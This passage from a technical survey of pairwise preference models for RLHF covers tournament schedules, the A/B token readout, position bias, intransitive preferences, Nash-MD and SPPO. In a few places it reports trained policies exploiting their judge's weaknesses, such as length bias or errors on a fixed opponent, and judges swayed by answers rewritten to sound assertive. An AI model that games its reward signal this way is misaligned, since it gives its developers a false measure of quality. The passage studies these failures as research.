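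PairRM's small size makes up for much of this. The compute for a pass is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. By this measure, all 56 PairRM passes take about two-thirds as much compute as 8 passes without reuse through a 6-billion-parameter scalar model like InstructGPT's. The 56 passes can also run in parallel.

Joint reading also limits how long the responses can be, since both have to fit in one sequence. PairRM's standard code allows 2,048 tokens in total. A 500-token prompt leaves 774 tokens for each response, and the code cuts off anything beyond that, even if it contains the decisive mistake.

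### Knockout tournaments

A developer who needs only the best response can use a knockout tournament, which compares responses in pairs and keeps the winners until one is left. This takes n − 1 comparisons, as many as the single pass, but the comparisons within a round can run in parallel. For 8 responses, a knockout takes three rounds, while the single pass takes seven sequential comparisons.

*Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) shows that a knockout can, with high probability, find a response close to the best using a number of comparisons proportional to n, even if individual verdicts are unreliable. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The result relies on repeating comparisons to average out random errors. Repetition would not help with PairRM, which always gives the same margin for the same input. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes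 a judge that writes out its reasoning and can reach a different verdict each time, so a majority vote over several samples can decide each match.

A strong response may still lose early to an even stronger one. This does no harm in best-of-n, which keeps only the winner, and *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) reports that such losses were "rarely a concern in practice". They matter more when a training algorithm needs the whole ranking, since the second-best response can be eliminated in the first round.

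In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) address this problem for agents that plan trips or write research reports. The policy writes one response by always choosing its most probable next token, and each of the other responses is first compared with that one. The results determine the seeding, and the bracket pairs the strongest seed with the weakest, so the best responses are unlikely to meet early. For 8 responses, this takes 7 comparisons for the seeding and 7 for the bracket. They found that random brackets lowered ranking accuracy, while seeded ones were nearly as accurate as comparing all pairs.

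### Swiss-style rounds and fitted scores

A Swiss tournament, a format used in chess, eliminates no one. Each round pairs responses with similar numbers of wins, so most comparisons are between responses of similar quality. *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (2026) cites a result for eight players when the stronger player always wins. After three rounds, the first and last places are certain to be correct, but the middle places may be wrong.

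Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, use Swiss-style rounds to rank a coding agent's attempts at the same task. The policy itself is the judge, and it can see a correct solution while judging. With fewer than five attempts, it compares every pair. For n attempts, where n is five or more, the number of rounds is

T = min(⌈log₂ n⌉ + 2, n − 1)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Eight attempts get five rounds of four comparisons, or 20 comparisons instead of 28. For six attempts, the schedule requires all 15 comparisons and saves nothing. The savings grow with larger groups, and 16 attempts would need 48 comparisons instead of 120.

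Wu and colleagues then fit a Bradley-Terry score s_i to each attempt by minimising

L = −Σ α · log σ(s_winner − s_loser) + (λ/2) · Σ s_i²

The first term is the scaled Bradley-Terry loss from HelpSteer2-Preference, where α (1, 2 or 3) is the strength of the judge's preference. The second term, weighted by λ, stops the score of an attempt that won all its comparisons from rising without limit. In the fit, a win against a strong attempt counts for more than a win against a weak one.

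Training on these scores and software test results raised a 14-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 32.1% to 34.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues. Wu and colleagues did not measure how much ranking accuracy they lost by leaving out 8 of the 28 comparisons. They also save compute by judging each pair in only one order, chosen at random, so their 20 comparisons take 20 passes. The table, by contrast, assumes both orders and uses the prompt and responses from the earlier example.

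| Schedule for 8 responses | Comparisons | Passes | Tokens | Measured loss compared with all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 56 | 72,800 | – |
| Swiss-style rounds | 20 | 40 | 52,000 | Not measured for this schedule |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 28 | 36,400 | Nearly none in ArenaRL |
| Random knockout | 7 | 14 | 18,200 | Lower ranking accuracy in ArenaRL |
| Single pass | 7 | 14 | 18,200 | Slight or none in LLM-Blender |

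Other Swiss tournaments have come close to the results of full comparison. *PsychePass* (2026) used four rounds to rank language models as therapists and found the ranking highly consistent with the one from comparing all pairs, at about half the cost. In *WATERFALL* (2026), a test on reinforcement learning checkpoints cost $15.40 for all pairs, $8.48 for Swiss rounds and $2.97 for a king-of-the-hill contest, which works like the single pass. At one checkpoint, the Swiss rounds found the same top three as all pairs. At an earlier checkpoint, the king-of-the-hill contest chose a different winner from the other two methods.

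Ranking a larger group of responses can take a smaller share of the possible comparisons. *Aligning with Human Judgement* (2024) describes PAIRS, a method that selects informative comparisons much like a sorting algorithm. It typically needed about 30% of the comparisons to match the accuracy of Elo ratings. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) fits scores to the judge's verdicts and, with many candidates, came close to the results of full comparison using only 2% of the pairs. Such a small share is impossible with 8 responses, because linking them all takes at least 7 of the 28 possible comparisons, or 25%.

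PAIRS assumes that preferences are transitive, so if A beats B and B beats C, it need not compare A with C. Fitted scores make a similar assumption. Both therefore lose one advantage of joint reading, the ability to represent cycles. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, instead compute a vector for each response separately, which needs only n passes for n responses and can still represent cycles.

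## The RLHF Workflow preference model and verdicts read from a single token

PairRM adds a new classifier to an encoder, but a generative language model can compare two responses without any new parts, because its output layer already gives a probability for every possible next token, including "A" and "B". In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a pairwise preference model of this kind from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also trained a scalar reward model from the same network on the same data, which allows a comparison of the two designs that LLM-Blender lacks.

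### Reading the answer token

The input template contains the prompt, then one response labelled A and another labelled B. Fine-tuning teaches the model to continue this text with the letter of the better response. To compare two responses, a program runs the model over the filled-in template once and reads the probabilities of the two letters, p_A and p_B, at the last position. The probability that the first response is better is then

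P(first beats second) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.20 and all other tokens together 0.20. The result is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75.

In terms of the two tokens' logits, z_A and z_B, the formula is the same as σ(z_A − z_B). With u_A and u_B for the tokens' rows in the output layer,

z_A − z_B = (u_A − u_B) · h_T

This is a linear head on the last hidden state h_T, much like a scalar reward model's, but its weights start from pretrained values instead of random ones. The main difference is that h_T comes from a text containing both responses, so the head outputs the preference as a single number instead of two scores to subtract. In the example, this number is log(0.60/0.20) ≈ 1.10.

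Training uses the ordinary next-token loss, which is −log p_A if the first response is better. In the example the loss is 0.51, and it splits into two parts:

−log p_A = −log(p_A + p_B) − log[p_A / (p_A + p_B)] = 0.22 + 0.29

The first part disappears once the model has learned to answer with one of the two letters, and the second is the loss on the preference. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) notes that a pairwise model minimises this kind of loss by predicting the true preference probability for every pair.

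### SLiC-HF's two ranking models

Dong and colleagues credit this readout partly to *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), which used it to judge summaries of Reddit posts. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues used Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons to fine-tune two versions of T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the answer. The pairwise version reads a post with two summaries and answers A or B. The single-response version reads a post with one summary and answers "Good" or "Bad", and the probability of "Good" is the summary's score.

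The pairwise model agreed with 73.23% of the validation labels and the single-response model with 71.34%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to noise from turning comparisons into separate judgements. This noise affects their single-response model more than it would a Bradley-Terry model. Their model is trained to label every winner good and every loser bad, so a decent summary that lost to an excellent one is labelled bad. The Bradley-Terry loss only requires the winner to score higher. The 1.9-point gap therefore reflects both cruder labels and the effect of reading the two responses together.

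Zhao and colleagues then used each model to train a policy. SLiC-HF raises the probability of a better summary relative to a worse one, so it only requires knowing which summary is better, not their scores. They used the pairwise model to run a knockout tournament among eight sampled summaries of each post, which gave seven pairs of winners and losers. The resulting policy beat the human-written reference summaries 86.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the policy trained with the single-response model. The pairwise model also judged these comparisons, which gives the policy trained with it an advantage.

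Human evaluation avoids this problem. People preferred the policy trained with the pairwise model to Stiennon and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter PPO policy 66% of the time. They preferred the policy trained with the single-response model to the PPO policy 56% of the time, which was not a statistically significant lead. Both new policies wrote longer summaries than the PPO policy, and their advantage largely disappeared when Zhao and colleagues controlled for length.

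### The matched test at 8 billion parameters

Dong and colleagues trained their two models for one epoch on a mixture of public preference datasets. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), which describes a similar Llama 3 8B preference model, puts its training set at about 700,000 pairs. These are the accuracies on RewardBench:

| Model, all from Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
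|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, without preference training | 93.6 | 44.3 | 71.3 | 73.5 |
| Scalar Bradley-Terry model | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Pairwise preference model | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 |

The two models differ by about four test pairs on Chat and three on Chat Hard, too few to mean much. The 1.9-point difference on Safety is about 14 pairs. The difference is much larger on Reasoning, where the pairwise model's error rate is 5.3% and the scalar model's is 13.6%. The models also differed in learning rate and batch size, but this seems unlikely to explain a gain confined mostly to one category.

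Dong and colleagues do not explain the gain. The most likely reason is that many Reasoning items pair correct code with a similar version that has a bug, and comparing answers detail by detail should help most with such pairs. Chat answers usually differ enough in quality that scoring them separately is sufficient.

The pairwise model could also benefit from pretrained skill at answering questions, since it keeps the output layer. That skill can't be the whole explanation, because the prompted model has it too and trails even the scalar model by 13 points on Reasoning.

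NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter label-only model is evidence against a general rule, because it trailed the plain Bradley-Terry model by 7 points on Reasoning. However, it learned from fewer than 7,000 pairs, and a model that reads both responses together may need far more examples, particularly of code and mathematics, to learn to compare them.

### Why the scalar model trained the policy

Despite these results, Dong and colleagues used the scalar model to train their policy. In each of three rounds, they took 20,000 prompts, sampled 16 responses to each, and used the best and worst responses as a training pair for DPO. They give three reasons for choosing the scalar model: it ranks n responses in a number of passes proportional to n, a length penalty is easy to subtract from its score, and it was about as good as the preference model outside reasoning tasks.

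The scalar model needed 960,000 passes for all three rounds. Comparing every pair in both orders would have taken 14.4 million longer passes. Finding only the best and worst of 16 responses requires 22 comparisons: eight to split the responses into winners and losers, seven to find the best winner, and seven to find the worst loser. In both orders, this comes to 2.6 million passes, which is still more computation than the scalar model needed but much less than comparing every pair.

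The length penalty of 0.001 points per character shortened the policy's responses by about 42%. It raised the policy's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 31.3 to 38.1, but the Arena Hard score fell from 29.1 to 22.1. A pairwise model could use a similar penalty by subtracting a multiple of the length difference from z_A − z_B, so this reason is mostly one of convenience.

The policy therefore never benefited from the preference model's accuracy on reasoning, though it might not have gained much. Dong and colleagues also trained a policy with UltraRM, which scores only 62.4 on Reasoning, 24 points below their own scalar model. That policy solved 78.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, compared with 80.7% for the policy trained with their scalar model. The two reward models differ in other ways too, so the results may not reflect reasoning accuracy alone.

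### Position bias

If a model gives a response a 0.80 chance of winning when it comes first, it should give that response the same chance when it comes second, but the A/B readout doesn't guarantee this. Llama's causal attention lets tokens in the second response attend to the first response, but not the reverse, so swapping the responses changes which one is processed with access to the other. The swap also changes the position encodings, which mark each token's position. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes position bias to causal attention and position encodings.

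The training data can make the bias worse. If the preferred response always came first, a model could reach a loss of zero by always answering A. Dong and colleagues therefore shuffled the two responses, so position no longer predicts the label. Shuffling does not force the model to prefer the same response when a pair is shown in the opposite order. Zhang and colleagues, who propose vectors as an alternative in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, describe the output of shuffled models as still "highly asymmetric".

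Suppose the model gives response X a 0.80 chance when X comes first, and response Y a 0.65 chance when Y comes first. The two probabilities should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.45. Combining both orders, as PairRanker does, removes the contradiction. Averaging the two estimates for X gives (0.80 + 0.35)/2 = 0.575, which leaves 0.425 for Y.

The logit differences show what averaging corrects. Let d be the model's real preference for X and b a constant bonus for coming first:

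X first: d + b = 1.39

Y first: −d + b = 0.62

Half the difference between the two lines is the preference, d ≈ 0.38, and half their sum is the bonus, b ≈ 1.00. The bonus is more than twice the preference, so whichever response comes first wins. A constant bonus reverses verdicts only on pairs where it exceeds the preference. This fits the observation in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that position bias is strongest when the responses are close in quality. If the bonus varies with the content of the responses, averaging still restores antisymmetry, but the verdict may be wrong.

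Whether the second pass over each pair is worthwhile depends on the size of the bias, which varies widely. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) measured it in trained pairwise models, and *FormalRewardBench* (2026) measured it in models judging formal mathematical proofs.

| Model | Test | Accuracy in the better order | Accuracy in the worse order | Average |
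|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | PPE-IFEval | 75.8 | 29.6 | 52.7 |
| RM-R1-7B, from Qwen 2.5 | InfoBench | 81.8 | 69.9 | 75.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Formal proofs | 85.0 | 69.7 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Formal proofs | 94.9 | 9.8 | 52.4 |

The average is the expected accuracy when the order is random. It is close to chance for two of the four models, so a test with a fixed order could make a nearly useless judge look good or terrible.

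On the formal proofs, models generally scored lower when comparing two proofs than when judging each one separately, so reading two proofs together does not always help with reasoning. The scoring rule explains some of the gap, because *FormalRewardBench* credits a comparison only if the verdict is right in both orders, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

Averaging out position bias helps little when a judge has little real preference. In *LCES* (2025), which graded essays by prompting language models to compare them, Mistral-7B changed 51.4% of its verdicts on one dataset when the essays swapped places, about as often as if it had chosen at random. Correcting for position raised its agreement with human grades only from 0.510 to 0.536, measured by quadratic-weighted κ. On the other dataset, the correction did not help GPT-4o-mini, whose agreement went from 0.633 to 0.630.

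Some methods reduce the bias during training. Reinforcement learning for the rubric-based model in the first of these studies randomised the order of responses, and the model's accuracy stayed stable when the responses were swapped. According to the survey, other developers also reward a judge for giving the same verdict in both orders. Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead change the model's attention, without retraining. They let the competing texts attend to each other in both directions and use the attention values to set the texts' relative positions. Setting the positions matters because PairRM already has bidirectional attention and still reads each pair twice.

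### Distraction by superficial features

Reading two responses together makes every difference between them easier to detect, including differences that should not matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this on four open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models were prompted to act as judges, not trained as reward models. Each judge compared responses in pairs and also rated each response separately from 1 to 7.

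The researchers first recorded which of two responses to an MT-Bench question each judge preferred. They then told another language model to make the losing response sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its factual claims, even false ones. The rewriting reversed about 35% of the pairwise verdicts but 9% of those based on separate ratings. The judges read every pair in both orders, so position bias does not explain the difference.

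In a second experiment, the judges had to assess only whether responses followed formatting instructions, which a program could check. When both responses followed all the instructions, separate ratings tied in 85 to 93% of cases, but the judges declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of direct comparisons. When one response broke one or two instructions but sounded assertive, accuracy fell sharply in direct comparisons and barely changed in separate ratings. Tripathi and colleagues also rewrote the answers of three low-ranked chatbots to be more assertive, which raised them much further in a ranking based on comparisons than in one based on ratings.

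Other studies of prompted judges support this. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini often picked different winners when they repeated a comparison between responses they scored nearly equally. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier findings that comparisons increase the influence of length and tone on both human and model judges, but also that they agree better with human judgements and are harder to fool with responses written to deceive the judge.

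### Robust scores or coarse scores

Separate ratings may be less affected by distracting features partly because they are also less sensitive to real differences. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested five judges on 403 pairs in which one response used a person's history appropriately and the other did not. When the judges rated each response separately from 1 to 5, they favored the right one in 63.0% of pairs, gave both the same rating in 35.9% and favored the wrong one in about 1%. When they compared the two directly, they were right in 89.0% of pairs and wrong in 11%, and they gave the same verdict in both orders for 90.5%. Direct comparison produced more errors but was more accurate overall, since breaking the ties at random would give the ratings an accuracy of only about 81%.

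The GPT-5 experiment in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* shows a similar pattern. Scoring responses separately produced ties in 59.8% of pairs, while comparing them directly produced ties in 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the reference labels favoured one response, and the comparisons were 78.5% accurate on these pairs. But comparison did not always help when the judge had to choose among four responses.

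Coarse scores can also hide a bias. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of models that judge speech, one judge gave louder recordings the same scores as the originals but chose the louder version in 59.1% of direct comparisons. Scalar reward models rarely give tied scores, so a small bonus for an assertive tone would change how they rank two nearly equal responses, while a judge with a seven-point scale might give both a 6.

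The 35% and 9% figures therefore don't carry over directly to a choice between PairRM or the A/B model and a scalar reward model. Training changes how a model judges, and both kinds of model learn a preference for confident or long answers if the annotators had one. Dong and colleagues measured length bias in two scalar models and found an average correlation between reward and length of 0.19 for UltraRM and 0.06 for their own. They did not measure it in their preference model. A fairer test would apply Tripathi and colleagues' rewrites to two models trained on the same labels, one scalar and one pairwise.

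Tripathi and colleagues also looked for intransitive preferences, using Llama 3 models to compare responses from a public dataset in varied orders. The 8-billion-parameter judge preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 10.8% of samples, and the 70-billion-parameter judge did so in 7.6%. Some of these cases may be noise in comparisons between responses of similar quality. Training a policy on the real cycles requires a method that uses only win probabilities.

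## Nash learning from human feedback and training without scores

Suppose response A beats B in 90% of comparisons, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 90%. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit makes each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Over one comparison with each rival, A averages 0.9 wins against B and 0.1 against C, for a total of 1. B and C also average 1 win each. Equal scores predict 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 win for every response, so they are the best fit, and the model predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

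The model's average loss is then 0.69 per comparison, the same as for guessing. A pairwise preference model that learns the three probabilities has a loss of about 0.33. Forcing the scalar model to rank the responses, instead of using its best fit, doesn't help much. The order A, B, C is right 90% of the time on two pairs and 10% on the third, for an average accuracy of 63%. More labels or a larger network would not change this, because the model would still give each response only one number.

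### Where cycles come from

Pooling the judgements of consistent people can produce a cycle, as in the earlier example of three labelers whose majorities were each two to one, but not one as strong as the 90% cycle. Any consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the three probabilities sum to at most 2 and can't all exceed two-thirds. When all three equal two-thirds, a perfect preference model has a loss of 0.64, not far below the 0.69 that results from giving all three responses equal scores.

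Stronger cycles occur only when individual judges are themselves inconsistent. For example, a reader might pick the friendlier of two answers unless the other is clearly more accurate. Suppose answer A is slightly friendlier and slightly less accurate than B, and B differs from C in the same way. The reader picks A over B and B over C, but the small differences in accuracy add up to make C clearly more accurate than A, so the reader picks C over A.

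### Evidence that cycles occur

The psychologist Amos Tversky observed in 1969 that people's preferences can be intransitive when several factors influence their decisions. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites this work as a reason to train policies without scores. Tversky's work predates language models, so it can't show how often annotators have intransitive preferences about responses.

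Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when there are no ties, some set of scores can reproduce every majority verdict if and only if the verdicts contain no cycle. They also prove that any cycle of more than three responses contains a cycle of three. When they simulated populations with random shares of the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% had a cycle.

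Their main result is that if at least three labelers each rank n responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. Most groups of three responses still have no cycle. With three random labelers, the probability of a cycle among three responses is 12/216, or about 5.6%. Sixteen responses contain 560 groups of three, so about 31 groups would be cyclic on average, and at least one cycle is nearly certain even though about 94% of the groups have none.

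Assuming random rankings also means assuming that no response is better than another, so Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, in which each response has a weight λ and labelers tend to rank responses with larger weights higher. But in this model, the probability that a randomly chosen labeler prefers response i to response j is λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The cycles come from taking majority votes in a small, fixed panel. If the weights differ and the panel grows while the set of responses stays the same, the majorities settle into the order of the weights. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that scores misrepresent the preferences of a large population.

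Tripathi and colleagues found more direct evidence in 2025, when Llama 3 judges gave intransitive verdicts, although some of these may be noise. Such cycles matter when a model supplies the training labels. None of this evidence measures how often cycles occur when humans compare language-model responses.

### Why scores depend on which responses people compare

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) point out a second problem in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. If scores can't reproduce the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses annotators compared.

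In the 90% cycle, suppose that the pairs come from a policy that writes A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. Munos and colleagues prove that the best fit reproduces each response's average win rate against the policy's own responses. C does well because it often meets A:

| Response | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 |
| B | 40% | −0.41 |
| C | 60% | 0.41 |

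The model now predicts that C beats B 70% of the time, although C wins only 10% of these comparisons. Training would push the policy towards C. If annotators then labelled the new policy's responses, B would get the highest score, because B beats C. The next round would favour A, and the one after that C again.

In the ideal case, what a preference model learns does not depend on how often each pair appears in the data, because the true win probability minimises its loss on every pair. Munos and colleagues therefore expect that a preference model can be reused across rounds of training, with new comparisons added, while a scalar model needs relearning. They acknowledge that with limited data a preference model still depends on the sample, since it will be less accurate on kinds of response that are rare in its training data.

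A poorly fitting Bradley-Terry model can reverse a majority preference even when the preferences contain no cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of five labelers rank three responses A-B-C and the other three rank them C-A-B. C beats each of the others by three votes to two, so scores in the order C, A, B would match every majority. But the Bradley-Terry fit puts A first, because all five labelers prefer A to B. It predicts that 58% of labelers prefer A to C, when only 40% do.

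### A game between two policies

Without scores, a developer needs another definition of a good policy. Munos and colleagues define it through a game. Two players each choose a policy, both policies write a response to the same prompt, and a preference model P gives the probability that the first response is better. The first player's payoff is this probability averaged over prompts and responses, written P(π beats π′), and the second player's is one minus that. The goal is the policy

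π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π beats π′)

which does best against its most dangerous opponent. When both players use π*, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Since the payoffs always sum to one and the game treats the players alike, π* wins at least half the time against any other policy.

In the 90% cycle, a policy that always writes A loses 90% of the time to one that always writes C. The equilibrium policy writes each response a third of the time and wins exactly 50% of the time against any mixture of the three. Liu and colleagues show that, assuming no ties, the equilibrium is a single response if and only if that response beats every other by a majority. This holds even if weaker responses form a cycle, so the equilibrium policy always gives the best answer to a maths question that clearly has one.

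Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium better reflects a divided population. In their example, 30.3% of people prefer response B to A, 34.8% prefer A to C, and 34.8% prefer C to B. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. A has a slightly higher Bradley-Terry score than B or C, so a policy that only maximises the score always writes A. The equilibrium policy writes A and B 34.8% of the time each and C 30.3% of the time. A small change in the group sizes could switch the score-maximising policy from A to B, but it would barely change the equilibrium.

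### Nash-MD step by step

In practice, Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty with weight τ that keeps each player close to the starting model μ, just as in ordinary RLHF. The penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. Their algorithm for finding it, Nash-MD, takes its name from mirror descent, a general optimisation method. For a single prompt with a short list of possible responses, it repeats three steps with a step size η:

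1. Mix the current policy π_t with the starting model to create an opponent, m(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ).
2. Compute each response's probability of beating a response drawn from this opponent, P(y beats m).
3. Set the new policy to π_(t+1)(y) ∝ m(y) · exp(η · P(y beats m)).

The sign ∝ means that the values are rescaled to sum to one. In the 90% cycle, if the current policy is 60% A, 20% B and 20% C, the starting model writes each response equally often, η = 1 and τ = 0.1, then the opponent is 57.3% A, 21.3% B and 21.3% C. Against this opponent, A wins 50% of the time, B 35.6% and C 64.4%. The new policy is 57.1% A, 18.4% B and 24.5% C. Probability moves to C because C usually beats A, which the current policy overuses.

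Plain self-play, in which a policy trains against an exact copy of itself, may never settle. As C becomes common, B starts to win, then A, and the policy can circle around the equilibrium. Such methods often guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges, and storing many past language models to compute that average is impractical. Munos and colleagues prove that with suitable step sizes the latest Nash-MD policy itself converges. After T steps, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

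A language model has far too many possible responses to list, so the version for language models, Nash-MD-PG, samples them. The current policy writes a response y, and the opponent writes y′. To create the opponent, the program averages the two models' logits at each token, giving weight 1 − β to the current policy and β to the starting model. This only approximates the mixture in step 1, which applies to whole responses. Training then treats

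P(y beats y′) − 1/2 − τ · log[π(y) / μ(y)]

as the reward for y. A response that beats its opponent with probability 0.75 gets a reward of 0.25 before the penalty. Each reward therefore costs one verdict on a pair, plus the writing of a second response.

### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested the method on the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues. They trained a preference model and a scalar reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 comparisons. The preference model read both summaries together and reached a peak test accuracy of about 78%, compared with 76% for the scalar model. They then trained smaller policies from the same fine-tuned model for 10,000 steps each. To compare two policies, they had PaLM 2 Large, a much larger language model from Google, judge 2,000 pairs of summaries, which gives a margin of error of at most 2.3 points.

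| Training method | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the RLHF policy |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the scalar model | 99.0% | – |
| Self-play (β = 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| Training against the starting model (β = 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

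The policy with β = 0.125 beat every other policy in the experiment. Self-play only tied with RLHF, so the gain depended on the choice of opponent and not just on replacing scores with win probabilities. The results also jump between neighbouring values of β by more than the margin of error, which suggests that individual training runs vary.

Munos and colleagues say they meant the experiment to illustrate the method, not to prove it superior to RLHF. The two approaches used different learned judges and KL weights, and no people evaluated the summaries. The experiment did not test whether the preferences contained cycles.

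### Turning verdicts into a reward for each response

Comparing each response with a single opponent gives a noisy reward, because the result depends on which opponent the program happened to sample. Averaging over a group reduces the noise. If a policy writes K responses to a prompt and the preference model compares every pair, the win rate of response i is

W_i = (1/K) · Σ_j P(y_i beats y_j)

where the sum includes the response's comparison with itself, which counts as 0.5. With five responses, one that beats the other four with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 has a win rate of 3.5/5 = 0.70. If the preference model satisfies antisymmetry, the win rates in a group always average 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 therefore plays the same role as subtracting the group's average score in RLOO, and unlike Bradley-Terry scores, win rates have a fixed range. If the group consists of A, B and C from the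 90% cycle, every win rate is 0.5, and training leaves the policy alone.

Comparing each response only with a fixed reference answer takes K comparisons, which is less computation than comparing every pair. But the choice of reference can mislead the policy. With A as the reference in the 90% cycle, C gets a win rate of 0.9 and B only 0.1, so the policy learns to write C, even though B beats C. The reward also becomes less useful once the policy is much better than the reference, because nearly every response wins and the reward hardly distinguishes a good response from an excellent one.

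The policy in the last row of the table was trained with a version of this approach, using fresh responses from a fixed model in place of a fixed answer. This policy had the lowest win rate in the table against both RLHF and the model it was trained to beat. Munos and colleagues suspect it exploited errors the preference model made when judging that particular opponent. A stronger reference would spread the rewards out more but would not solve the problem of cycles.

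### Self-Play Preference Optimization with PairRM

Wu, Sun and colleagues use win rates within a group in Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO). In each round, the policy writes five responses per prompt, and PairRM, the small model that reads two responses together, compares them. Training then minimises

L = [log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − η · (W(y) − 1/2)]²

where π_t is the policy at the start of the round. The loss asks the policy to make a response more likely if it wins more than half its comparisons and less likely if it wins fewer. Repeating this update is a classic way to find the equilibrium of a game, though the guarantee covers the average policy over all rounds and not the last one.

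DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the better and worse responses, measured relative to the old policy. Training can therefore widen this gap while making both responses less likely. SPPO gives each response its own target, so it raises the probability of the better one and lowers that of the worse one.

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 for three rounds of about 20,000 prompts each. To make the comparison with DPO fair, they trained on only the best and worst of the five responses to each prompt. They also ran IPO, which, like DPO, trains on the gap between two responses. PairRM supplied the preferences for their method, DPO and IPO. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares a policy's answers with its own.

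| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral before training | 17.1% | 14.7% | 1,676 |
| DPO, after three rounds | 22.3% | 23.4% | 2,189 |
| IPO, after three rounds | 20.1% | 22.5% | 2,760 |
| Snorkel's DPO model | 26.4% | 30.2% | 2,736 |
| SPPO, after three rounds | 28.5% | 31.0% | 2,163 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct before training | 22.9% | 22.6% | 1,899 |
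| Llama with SPPO, after three rounds | 38.8% | 39.9% | 2,066 |

SPPO also raised Mistral's Arena Hard score from 12.6 to 23.3, while Snorkel's model, which another team trained with DPO and PairRM, scored 20.7. SPPO's MT Bench score fell after the first round and ended at 7.59, barely above the original 7.51. The DPO model's accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 41.9% to 32.3%, but SPPO's stayed about the same, at 42.7%.

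When PairRM was the judge, the final IPO policy beat the final SPPO policy. Wu and colleagues attribute this to PairRM's bias toward long responses, which IPO seems to have exploited. Choosing the best of 16 SPPO responses with PairRM still raised the length-controlled win rate to 32.1%, so PairRM remained useful for judging the trained policy's responses.

These results favour SPPO's loss over DPO's, but they don't show that scores are inadequate, because every method used the same pairwise model. When Wu and colleagues estimated win rates from only the best and worst responses, the final length-controlled win rate was 28.3%, almost the same as when they averaged over all five. AlpacaEval 2 compares each policy with one fixed opponent, so it doesn't measure how close a policy is to the equilibrium.

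Zhang and colleagues came closer to a direct test in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, where they proposed GPM, a vector-based preference model. They trained policies with SPPO using either GPM or a Bradley-Terry reward model. Under the same settings, GPM consistently led to higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2, but these were raw win rates, which favour longer responses.

### Whether scores are good enough

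A defender of scores can reply that the errors are usually small. Liu and colleagues prove that, if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, then as the KL penalty approaches zero, RLHF and the preference game lead to the same response. Munos and colleagues show that the two goals can differ when a constraint, such as a strong KL penalty, restricts the policy, but the difference in their example is tiny. The three responses have scores of 0, log 2 and log 9, and a policy that uses the first and last must write the first twice as often as the last. Using only those two responses maximises the average score, but always writing the middle response beats that policy 50.5% of the time.

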